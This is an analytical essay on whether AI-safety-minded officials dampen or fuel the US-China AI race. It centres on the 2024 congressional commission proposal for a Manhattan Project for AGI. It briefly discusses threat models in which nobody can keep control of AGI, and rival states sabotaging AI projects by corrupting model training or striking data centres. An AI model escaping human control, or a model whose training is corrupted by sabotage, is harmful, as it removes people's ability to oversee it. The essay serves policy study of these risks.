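# Do safety-minded staff in defense and intelligence agencies temper or amplify the AI race with China?

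## The dispute and the theory it draws on

Some people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, work on the problem from inside the US national security system. These safety-minded insiders hold posts in the Pentagon, in the intelligence agencies or on the White House's security staff, or they belong to the commissions and think tanks that advise those bodies. People who share their worry disagree about whether the insiders' presence calms the rivalry between the United States and China or makes it worse.

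A machine-learning researcher who fears an AI catastrophe might be offered a job at a Pentagon office that plans the military's use of AI. Some friends would urge her to take it. They would argue that officials already hold views about Chinese AI, some of them overblown, and that someone who understands the technology can correct those and get testing and safeguards into documents that would otherwise omit them. Other friends would argue that she would intensify the race she fears. In their view, her expertise would lend weight to plans for outpacing China, and she would have to present safety as a means of winning because her colleagues respond to little else. They would add that after a few years she might come to believe that argument herself.

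None of the friends thinks haste is good. They disagree about what effect a safety-minded person has on official language and policy after joining a defense or intelligence agency. Much of the argument depends on race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest between the US and China that one side must win.

### Who the insiders are and how they get in

It is hard to say how many safety-minded insiders there are, because organization charts do not show people's motives. Career advice gives the clearest view of what they set out to do, which on paper is to temper the race. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do as much good as possible, published *Working in US AI policy* in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The guide lists the Department of Defense and the intelligence community among the places where a person worried about catastrophic AI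 risk might work. One of the aims it lists is to reduce the risk of an "AI arms race", in which competition between nations or companies outruns safeguards. It also warns that belief in a race, mistaken or not, could sharpen the rivalry, as it did in the nuclear competition of the Cold War.

Later advice from the same organization about working at the Pentagon is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, from November 2025, names Defense and Commerce as especially promising departments, and a footnote counts the intelligence community, a network of 18 agencies and services, among the guide's five best bets. But 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, an undated career review, lists Defense with a warning about "significant potential for harm" and says the organization has not recommended many roles there. The two judgments are compatible, since an office with a lot of influence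 can do a lot of damage, but they would send rather different signals to someone with a job offer. The review also names ways of doing accidental harm in government, such as tying AI safety to one political camp or giving the impression that somebody has the risks under control. It does not list feeding a race with China among them, though the warning about Defense may well refer to it.

People enter government by several routes. Fellowships offer funding, training and a first network, and let people skip much of the slow federal hiring process. Competition for them is stiff. The Federation of American Scientists introduced one group in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, and its members will write policy proposals on topics such as how the government tests frontier models. New administrations also hire from think tanks that share their politics, and a junior researcher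 sometimes follows a senior colleague into office. RAND and similar contractors do research for the agencies from outside, and people move back and forth between them. At the top are roughly 4,000 political appointees across the executive branch, who shape strategy far more than ordinary civil servants do and leave by the end of the administration.

Most White House posts and many defense and intelligence posts require a security clearance, which can take more than a year to get, and worrying foreign ties count against an applicant. This probably keeps out some of the people who know Chinese AI researchers best. White House staff must advance the administration's policies even if they disagree with them, and 80,000 Hours tells readers to expect colleagues who do not put AI safety first.

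Paul Scharre's career gives an idea of the position safety-minded staff are in. A former Army Ranger, he led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. He is now a vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It is arguable whether he is motivated chiefly by catastrophic risk, but he has been about as close to policymaking as anyone with that motivation could hope to be. His fears about accidents with military AI are at least as concrete as his fears about adversaries. Yet he told TIME that this is a minority view in the national security world, which tends to put staying ahead of competitors first.

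### Three things called a race

Scharre is also the best-known critic of the phrase "AI arms race". People use the word "race" for at least three different things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

In political science, an arms race is a pattern of military spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which the military spending of two or more nations grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace took 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm. In an arms race, growth is above 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. The battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a standard example.

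Scharre gives two reasons why AI does not fit the definition of an arms race. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and most investment in it is private and unrelated to arms. Second, military spending on AI was small. An outside estimate for fiscal year 2020 put the Pentagon's AI research and development at about $5 billion, or 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion.

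That share has since gone up, though by how much depends on what Congress does. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre put it at roughly 1 percent. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, later reported that the Trump administration's $1.45 trillion request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. That is about 4 percent of the total. Most of it is a single $46 billion item for computing infrastructure, much of which the government would own, in the *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The same document lists $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against drones. Counting all of that as AI too would bring the share nearer to 8 percent, but a lot of it would pay for aircraft, interceptors and shipping containers.

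Both sums are only requests, however, and belong to a $350 billion package that depends on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. In November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations panel, thought Congress was "out of time" to use it, and that the final total would probably be closer to $1 trillion. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, but drones and counter-drone systems get $6.2 billion in all. If Congress does not fund the $46 billion for computing, MeriTalk's figure falls to $12.5 billion, a little over 1 percent of a $1.1 trillion budget and about the share Scharre gave.

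Wallace's test concerns growth in the whole military budget, and by that measure the request does look like part of an arms race. MeriTalk earlier reported an increase of $445 billion, or 44 percent in one year. But 44 percent growth to about $1.5 trillion implies a starting point of roughly $1 trillion, so a final total near $1 trillion would mean almost no growth. The test also requires a matching surge in China, and the rivalry has to be the cause, which is hard to show for a package that includes $36 billion largely for barracks and other facilities. The "arms race" label still fits badly, though somewhat less badly than it did in 2021.

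Scharre instead sees a contest to adopt AI, in which the advantage goes to the country whose companies, agencies and armed forces learn to use the technology well. His precedent is industrialization. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, and military power shifted accordingly. Such a contest has no end point, and much of what a country gains from it, in health care or productivity, takes nothing away from anyone else.

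The race to AGI is different. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and people who speak of a race to it usually imagine a finish line. The first country to reach AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Pentagon budgets are a poor measure of this race because private companies do most of the work. Counts of AI-guided drones are also a poor measure because they reveal little about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI first. An insider could easily try to temper one race and amplify the other, for example by arguing against the hasty fielding of autonomous weapons while urging a larger national effort to reach AGI ahead of China.

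Scharre rejects the arms-race label but still sees danger in the competition, which he describes as a security dilemma. In the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 definition, many of the steps a state takes to make itself more secure make others less so. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the others cannot be sure whether the steps are defensive, so they take precautions of their own, and everyone may end up worse off. Scharre worries in particular that the mere perception of a race will lead militaries to cut short their testing. They have done so before with less novel machines, such as the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the Osprey program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

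If perception can have this much influence, the way officials talk about China and AI is itself a cause of danger, and an insider who changes how they talk can affect that danger even before any policy changes.

### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the idea its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and scholars who follow them are called the Copenhagen School. The school was partly responding to other scholars who wanted to extend the word "security" to more and more problems. Its members feared that this would carry over the habits of military emergency to those problems, with escalating responses outside the usual legal and political limits.

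Suppose a senator declares at a hearing that China is about to build AGI, that the United States will not survive as a free country if it does, and that Congress must fund a crash program exempt from the normal rules on contracts and disclosure. The senator is the securitizing actor, Chinese AGI is the existential threat, and the United States is the referent object, meaning the thing under threat. The audience is Congress, and perhaps the public. The exemptions are the exceptional measures. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* reduces the analysis to three questions: security for whom, from what, and by whom? When the referent object is all of humanity, scholars speak of macrosecuritization.

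At this point the senator has only made a securitizing move. Buzan and his colleagues treat such a statement as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. According to another article in E-International Relations, the audience has to accept the move before anyone can set normal procedures aside. Audiences do sometimes refuse. If the committee just funds some AI research through the regular budget, the senator's move has not led to securitization. Mark Salter's chapter on failed securitization, in a volume by Balzacq, Léonard and colleagues, takes up counter-terrorism programs, where one might have expected fear to win the audience over. On AI itself, Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, points to American efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether they succeed depends on European firms and governments, many of which have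 found the hardware satisfactory.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde name three conditions that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed. The statement should follow the usual script of security, with a threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should have standing with the audience. The supposed threat should involve something people already find alarming, such as tanks on a border. Stritzel (2007) finds the scheme vague in places and in tension with itself, and sees its treatment of the audience as one of its weak spots. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* also criticizes the theory for assuming a receptive audience that simply grants or withholds its assent.

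That is too simple for government agencies. A claim about Chinese AI passes from analysts to their superiors, other departments, the White House and the committees that control funding, and each of them can strengthen, weaken or withhold it. A safety-minded insider may be a speaker at one stage and a listener at the next. The hopeful view of insiders rests largely on their refusing, as listeners, to pass along exaggerated claims. The critics think of insiders mainly as speakers with unusual standing.

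A securitization succeeds when people are persuaded that something is a threat, whether the threat is real or imaginary. The theory therefore cannot settle whether China is racing to AGI or whether losing such a race would be a disaster, and calling a warning a securitizing move is not an argument against it.

The reverse process, desecuritization, moves an issue out of emergency handling and back into ordinary political bargaining. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally prefer it in the long run. Tempering the race might also take other forms, though, because later writers have described security language that stops short of emergency.

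### Threat logic and risk logic

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American texts on AI, distinguishes threat logic from risk logic, adapting earlier work by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. In threat logic, the classic kind, the speaker describes direct harm to something valued, usually from an identifiable enemy, and asks for defense by exceptional means, including secrecy and freedom from normal constraints. In risk logic, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an enemy, and asks for precautions such as safety margins, monitoring, better governance, and a society that can withstand the harm. Ordinary politics differs from both in treating the issue as one to manage by trading it off against other goods.

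A single hazard can fit all three forms. One example is the possibility that an AI model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen by explaining steps that used to require years of laboratory training.

An official who treats the misuse of AI in biology as an ordinary regulatory problem will say that AI models, like many products, are useful but open to misuse, and that the law should weigh the benefits against the risks. Legislators might make developers liable for harm they could have foreseen, and might exempt university laboratories because the research is worth some risk. Industry lobbies for looser rules and public health groups for tighter ones, and legislators can revise the law the next year.

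The official could instead present the same facts as a risk. On this account, models are getting better at biology, nobody knows exactly at what point they become dangerous, and an outbreak would be hard to reverse, so the sensible course is to stop well short of that point. Developers would have to test models for dangerous biological knowledge before release, with a margin for error. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders, and hospitals would get money for early detection. None of these measures depends on treating China as an enemy, and since a pathogen that escapes in Wuhan or Maryland endangers both countries, each has a reason to share test methods with the other.

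If the official instead says that China's military is using AI to design biological weapons and that the United States has months to respond, the threat has an antagonist and a deadline, and the government takes different measures. It classifies its research on what models can do, cuts Chinese scientists off from American models and laboratories, and starts a crash program in defensive biology with little outside review. Sharing test methods with Beijing now looks like helping the enemy. Chinese officials see a secret American biology program and cannot tell whether it is defensive, which is another instance of the security dilemma.

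Some policies fit both descriptions. Guarding a model against theft makes sense under the risk description, because thieves might misuse it, and under the threat description, because the thieves might be Chinese. An insider who favors tighter security at AI companies could defend it on either ground, and a reader of the resulting policy could not tell which argument had prevailed. Risk logic is not always the right choice, either. If a hostile state were building such a weapon, an official who spoke only of safety margins would be misleading the public. The distinction helps identify what kind of policy a description invites, but which description is true depends on the facts.

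### What it would mean to temper or to amplify

Here, an insider tempers the race if official language or policy ends up less inclined toward race framing, threat logic and exceptional measures than it would have been without that person, and amplifies the race if it ends up more inclined. Because both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, the tone of an insider's own words is a bad guide to their effect. A hawkish memo tempers the race if the person who would otherwise have held the job would have written a more hawkish one, and a mild, careful memo amplifies it if the subject of a Chinese AGI program would otherwise never have reached the secretary.

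Jake Sullivan, national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, illustrates the difficulty. In an interview that 80,000 Hours republished, he called for "managed competition", in which the United States and China "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to avoid conflict. He also listed existential risk as one of four categories that officials should think about. His position combines race framing with precaution, and whether it tempered the race depends on what another adviser would have said in those years.

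Two comparisons are also possible, and they can give different answers. The researcher with the job offer should ask who would take the post if she refused. Someone judging the whole practice has to ask what would have happened if none of these people had gone into government, in which case AGI might have stayed a fringe topic in Washington for longer. Each insider could be milder than her replacement even if the group as a whole brought AGI to the government's attention and raised alarm about it.

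Secrecy makes either comparison hard to carry out. The Department of War requested $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". Its public explanation is that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities", and the details are classified. People who work on such programs cannot say what they argued for, and outsiders do not see the drafts. Even without classification, much of the good that officials believe they do leaves no record. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they seldom achieved something remarkably good and more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. The organization could not vet their stories, and policies that were never adopted are difficult to examine.

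This may skew the public record in the critics' favor. Outsiders can read the belligerent sentences in a published strategy but rarely learn of more belligerent ones that someone cut. But classification would also hide an insider who exaggerated how advanced a Chinese program was in a closed briefing. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what people say after they leave, how a text changes between versions, and what an agency does when a group of officials departs at once.

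## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a 12-member panel that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects American security. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI were dismayed, and some wondered whether their own colleagues had helped bring the proposal about.

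### What the commission asked for

Besides funding, the commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies mostly run on annual budgets, so a company building something expensive for the government faces the risk that Congress will stop funding it the next year. Multiyear contracts reduce that risk.

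The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI suppliers' products a "DX rating". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and DX is the higher of the system's two ratings. If a manufacturer could fill only one of two orders for processors, one from a hospital network and one from an AGI contractor with a DX rating, it would have to fill the contractor's order first.

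In their short recommendation, the commissioners did not name a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the project, and they did not mention safety testing or how anyone would keep control of the finished system. They also defined AGI inconsistently, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so the project's managers could not tell when they had finished.

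The recommendation is incomplete as a securitizing move on its own, because it calls for a race without saying what would happen if the United States lost. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described those stakes in a chapter of the full report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, and that Chinese progress could weaken deterrence in the Pacific. Applied to AGI, this makes the commission the securitizing actor and a China that builds AGI first the threat. The referent object is the United States, or more exactly its lead over China, rather than humanity as a whole.

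The measures are milder than the name suggests. Agencies already sign some multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon gives DX ratings to a few weapons programs. The commission did not ask for secrecy or for a waiver of safety law. But the original Manhattan Project is best known for being secret and producing a weapon, and a reader in Beijing could reasonably expect the same of its successor. Nine days after the report came out, China Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, quoted a critic of the plan who said that Washington now treated almost all Chinese technology as a security threat.

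The commission's formal audience was Congress, and it addressed its letter to Senator Patty Murray, then president pro tempore of the Senate, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. The commission had the kind of standing that the Copenhagen School thought would help a securitizing move succeed. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, presented the members' unanimous vote as a sign of strong bipartisan consensus on China. But that vote covered the whole report, from AGI to customs rules for cheap parcels, so it does not show how many of the 12 members cared much about AGI. The members chose their ten most important recommendations in a separate vote.

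The reasoning behind the proposal is clearer in a hearing the commission held nine months earlier. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, opened the hearing. According to the transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), he pointed out that China has four times the population of the United States. If Chinese workers became as productive as American ones, China could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military. "So parity means the West is losing," he concluded. The arithmetic is correct, but on this view only a permanent American lead counts as safe, and evidence that China is behind cannot reassure anyone for long.

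### The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI

The commission's technology chapter describes China as mostly trying to catch up. The commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and quoted the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, as saying that Chinese firms were at least two years behind in AI. It also thought censorship might hold Chinese models back, since companies must prepare at least 20,000 test questions to show that their chatbots give politically safe answers.

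Some of the evidence, though, suggested that China was catching up. The share of the world's elite AI researchers who worked in China rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent. By June 2024 some analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. The commission itself called China's AI effort a "mixed success".

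None of this concerns AGI. Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing a book on the race to superintelligence, went through the report the day it appeared and found the term only in the passages that recommend building it. Yet Helberg had just told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Reuters printed the claim unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than a report of nearly 800 pages. Lovely asked why the commission had left out solid evidence if it existed, though he did not claim to know that Helberg was wrong.

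Lovely also looked at the plan that China's State Council published in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target for the size of the industry, which he put at about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast for the Chinese AI market in 2030 was $155 billion. The target was therefore only somewhat above what forecasters expected from ordinary growth. That is surprisingly low for a government that expects AGI to transform its economy.

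Lovely also listed basic technical errors that appear in the chapter. The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. It calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and says that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text". The commission also made an arithmetic error that Lovely did not mention. It credits three Chinese cloud companies with 33, 28 and 22 clusters of data centers abroad, but gives the total as 81 instead of 83.

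A commenter who welcomed Lovely's challenge still thought the list of errors was beside the point, because someone can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely replied that somebody who knows the products ought to read the draft before a commission calls for a militarized race. Both have a point. The errors are no evidence about China's plans, but they do suggest that nobody with a working knowledge of AI had much say over the final text, so the commission apparently lacked a safety-minded insider who could have caught them. The staff list in its report to Congress consists mainly of analysts for economics and trade or for security and foreign affairs, and no job title on it mentions technology.

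The same commenter objected, more persuasively, that Lovely had relied on an official document from 2017, and that nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI since then, probably including the Chinese leadership. Lovely answered that he had cited newer material as well. A few days before the report came out, Xi Jinping had reportedly called for more dialogue when he met President Biden in Lima. In July 2024, the Communist Party had released a document that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, read as a sign that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Lovely had warned his readers to be skeptical of such statements. He found it most telling that the commission had every reason to look for evidence that China was racing and had not produced any.

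That argument is stronger as a criticism of the commission than as evidence about China. A secret program would not show up in open sources, and the commission had received classified briefings, parts of which it could put in a classified annex. So the lack of public evidence does not prove that the commissioners had none. But the way they later defended the idea makes it seem unlikely that they had secret evidence.

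Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, a claim that helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The comparison fits in that news outlets repeated an unsupported claim from hawkish speakers both times. It fits less well because those who warned of a missile gap said the enemy was ahead, while the commission said the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project may be the closer precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and most kept working after American investigators learned, late in the war, that Germany was nowhere near having one.

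### How the commissioners defended it

In early February 2025 Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, answered questions from Axios, a news site. Kuiken called it critical for the United States to reach AGI first and said he had proposed the idea. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time with its progress, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to discover that progress for them. His argument suggests that he had not seen a secret report of a Chinese AGI program.

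Kuiken argued from precaution. He did not know how advanced China was, so he wanted the United States to act as though China might be very advanced. Precaution is typical of reasoning about risk, but Kuiken applied it only to China's program and not to the American one, which made uncertainty a reason to speed up.

A similar exchange took place at the February 2024 hearing. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at RAND, testified that he had not seen much in Chinese military writings about the use of TikTok or location data, though the risk existed in theory. Commissioner Michael Wessel replied, according to the commission's transcript, "So if we can think of it, they have thought of it," and added that the Chinese were probably putting it into practice. Under that assumption, an expert cannot ease concern about a threat by reporting that he has found little evidence of it.

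Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week, though he acknowledged that there were risks along the way that the country would have to discuss. His preference addresses who should own AGI rather than whether any owner could control it, and the owner's form of government offers little protection if nobody can. Schriver was untroubled by the administration's light approach to regulation and said he would worry more if the country were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

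DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just startled American investors with a cheap and capable model. Schriver called the timing of the news "really quite helpful", because the administration was considering tighter export controls. DeepSeek's success was evidence that the American lead in models was smaller than many people had believed, but not that China had a state program to build AGI.

### Whether safety-minded people had a hand in it

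The proposal started an online argument among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. One of them, evidently distressed, wrote that the movement shared the blame. The main evidence this person gave was a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher mentored by a senior figure in the movement, urged the United States to build superintelligence before China.

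Others rejected the charge. One said that Aschenbrenner's mentors had surely not hoped for an arms race, and that blaming the whole movement was like blaming the physicists of the 1930s for the atomic bomb. But a few of those physicists did urge the American government to look into a bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, which weakens the analogy as a defense. Another participant passed on rumors that senior people in AI policy had been hawkish on China for years, but gave the rumors only about even odds of being true, which makes them too weak to use as evidence. A more interesting suggestion was that ordinary arguments about AI safety could lead an outsider to the commission's conclusion. A politician who reads that AGI will be enormously powerful, and that regulation at home is futile because China will not follow it, may well decide to try to build AGI first.

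The commission heard 59 witnesses in 2024. One participant in the argument searched the witness list for organizations close to effective altruism and found only the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank started with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. Two CSET analysts had testified. The participant skimmed their statements and thought them vaguely favorable to a race, but found no passage that clearly called for one.

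Even vague enthusiasm for the project is hard to find in Luong (2024), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which does not mention AGI. Ngor Luong testified about how China pays for AI, and much of what she described was waste. For example, regions with hardly any AI companies had set up funds to invest in AI. China had also trained only about a tenth of the AI workers it needed. Her first recommendation was that American policymakers get accurate, evidence-based assessments of Chinese technology. A more hawkish recommendation concerned the Treasury's plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI software made exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Luong wanted the rule to cover software intended even partly for those uses. That would slow China down without speeding the United States up, though she also noted that American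 restrictions were pushing Beijing harder toward self-sufficiency.

Her colleague Jack Corrigan (2024) discussed government bans on Chinese telecommunications equipment and cameras in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. He argued that bans should concentrate on places like military bases, because a compromised device there poses a very different danger from the same device in an elementary school in rural Illinois. He also pointed out that Chinese hackers had broken into the State Department's email through a flaw in a Microsoft product. If his testimony affects the AI race at all, it calms it slightly.

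The search for CSET's name missed other witnesses with some connection to AI safety. Two came from RAND, whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had earlier founded CSET. Another, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), drew on work by its AI Safety and Stability Project. His written testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), described public information about the AI systems the Chinese military actually uses as "sparse". He judged that none of China's lethal weapons seemed to have meaningful autonomy based on AI. In the discussion afterward, he said that the United States would have to push hard to keep up with China in putting military AI into use, and immediately added that the systems had to be safe and reliable. A think-tank affiliation does not reveal anyone's motives, so it is uncertain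 how many of these people count as safety-minded insiders.

The commission's use of this material is more revealing than its witness list. In its technology chapter, the commission quotes Luong and two colleagues as saying that most Chinese government investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions". It relies on CSET for a finding that a Huawei AI chip had improved less than the company advertised. A footnote cites Helen Toner of CSET and two co-authors, who had argued that a Chinese model celebrated for its size was less impressive than it looked. CSET had been giving the commission similar messages for years. At a 2019 hearing, according to CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, Jeff Ding stressed the American advantage in the foundations of the technology.

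The analysts best placed to correct exaggerated fears of China corrected some of them, and the commission published the corrections, but this was not enough to stop it from recommending a race. Nobody appears to have asked these witnesses about an AGI project, and they are unlikely to have argued against one because the idea was not yet public. By his own account, Kuiken was the source of the proposal inside the commission. Aschenbrenner's essay may have influenced him, but the only evidence for this is that it came out after the February hearing and before the commission finished its research in October 2024. There is no sign in the record that safety-minded people wrote or promoted the recommendation.

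CSET's analysts kept testifying after the recommendation came out. Dohmen (2025) opened her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* by thanking Schriver and Kuiken, who chaired her hearing the same week Axios published their defense of the AGI project.

### Two arguments that the race defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to the idea of such a project in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They grant the assumptions that make a race attractive, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They derive three dangers from these assumptions. A rival that sees the United States approaching such an advantage has a strong reason to attack before the United States gains it. Competitors afraid of losing will skimp on the work needed to keep the system under control.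 And if the United States wins and keeps control, a few people will hold more power than the checks of a liberal democracy can contain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a safe victory at 100, mutual restraint at 70, defeat at 10, and a catastrophe (war or loss of control) at 0. If its rival is holding back, racing is worthwhile only when the chance of a safe victory is above 70 percent. If the rival is already racing and holding back means certain defeat, racing is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 10 percent.

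The case for racing depends mostly on how bad defeat would be and whether the rival is already racing. Some people in the online argument thought that others in their movement rated an AGI loyal to Beijing about as bad as one that nobody controls. A government with that view would join a race at almost any odds. Helberg's unsupported statement to Reuters that China is racing matters so much because restraint is usually sensible only if the rival is not.

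In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejects a Manhattan Project on similar grounds. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. Wang had earlier taken a hawkish position. According to *AI*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, he told the House Armed Services Committee that AI would have an impact similar to that of nuclear weapons and that the country that brought new technology into warfare fastest would win.

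Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state on the verge of superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Those rivals would therefore try to stop it. They could plant spies, corrupt a model's training through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers, which are too big to hide. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, a crash program would provoke the attacks it was supposed to make impossible. They recommend that the United States make the threat of sabotage clear enough to deter everyone, keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and continue to compete in chip production and the military use of AI.

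The three oppose a bid for an AGI monopoly but favor a contest to adopt AI, so they are trying to temper one race while running another. The weak point in their argument is the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but no one has defined when an AI project becomes intolerable to rivals, and a government that guesses wrong might bomb a data center that was training an ordinary product. A standing threat to bomb data centers is also among the most exceptional measures a government could take. Katzke and Futerman would rather have the two governments agree on limits and verify each other's compliance, which is safer if it can work but requires much more trust.

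### What became of the proposal

Congress did not create the program in the year that followed. It took a much smaller step in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025 and requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee is to study how the technology may develop, up to and including AGI, what rivals are doing, and how the military should handle the risks.

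In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which it describes as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order also refers to a race for global dominance in AI, but it directs the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for using AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. It does not set AGI as a goal or give AI suppliers a DX rating.

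The Department of War has requested $46 billion for computing infrastructure in fiscal year 2027, which is closer to the scale the commission may have had in mind. But the request covers military computing in general, and Congress may well not fund it.

The commission moved on to other priorities. The top item on its 2025 list of recommendations to Congress was a plan to merge export controls, sanctions enforcement and technology monitoring in a single agency, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune (*US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*). In April 2026 it held a hearing on China's strategy for data, where Lohn, who leads a small research team at CSET, described chips, models and the other foundations of AI as areas of intense competition with China (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

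By the Copenhagen School's strict test, the move failed, because the audience did not adopt the exceptional measures and instead handled AGI through a committee and the regular budget. The race framing did much better, since a president repeated both the race and the Manhattan Project comparison a year later. It is unclear how much the commission contributed to that, because the comparison was in use before the commission adopted it. AFCEA had already written of a "Manhattan Project moment" in its account of Wang's testimony.

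The lack of a program does not show that Congress doubted the threat. American companies were already spending enormous sums on the race to AGI, so a member of Congress could accept the commission's whole argument and still see no reason to spend public money on a program.

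## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

The commission wanted the United States to reach AGI first for the sake of American power, but some people who fear an AI catastrophe want the same thing for safety reasons. They think a large American lead would leave time to make advanced AI controllable, and that a close contest would not. An insider who believes this will not try to temper the race, and may well count it as a success if her work speeds up the American side.

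Accounts conflict on how many people hold this view. When effective altruists argued over the commission's proposal, one reported that many people worried about extinction had voiced very hawkish opinions at an AI security conference in Las Vegas. Another thought there was a fairly strong consensus in the movement that arms races are bad. A third recalled that beating China had been the mainstream position just before ChatGPT came out in 2022. All three could be right, since they were describing different groups and years.

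### The case for a large lead

The best-known version of the argument is in Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the national security site Lawfare, thought the assumptions behind that date needed a much closer look.

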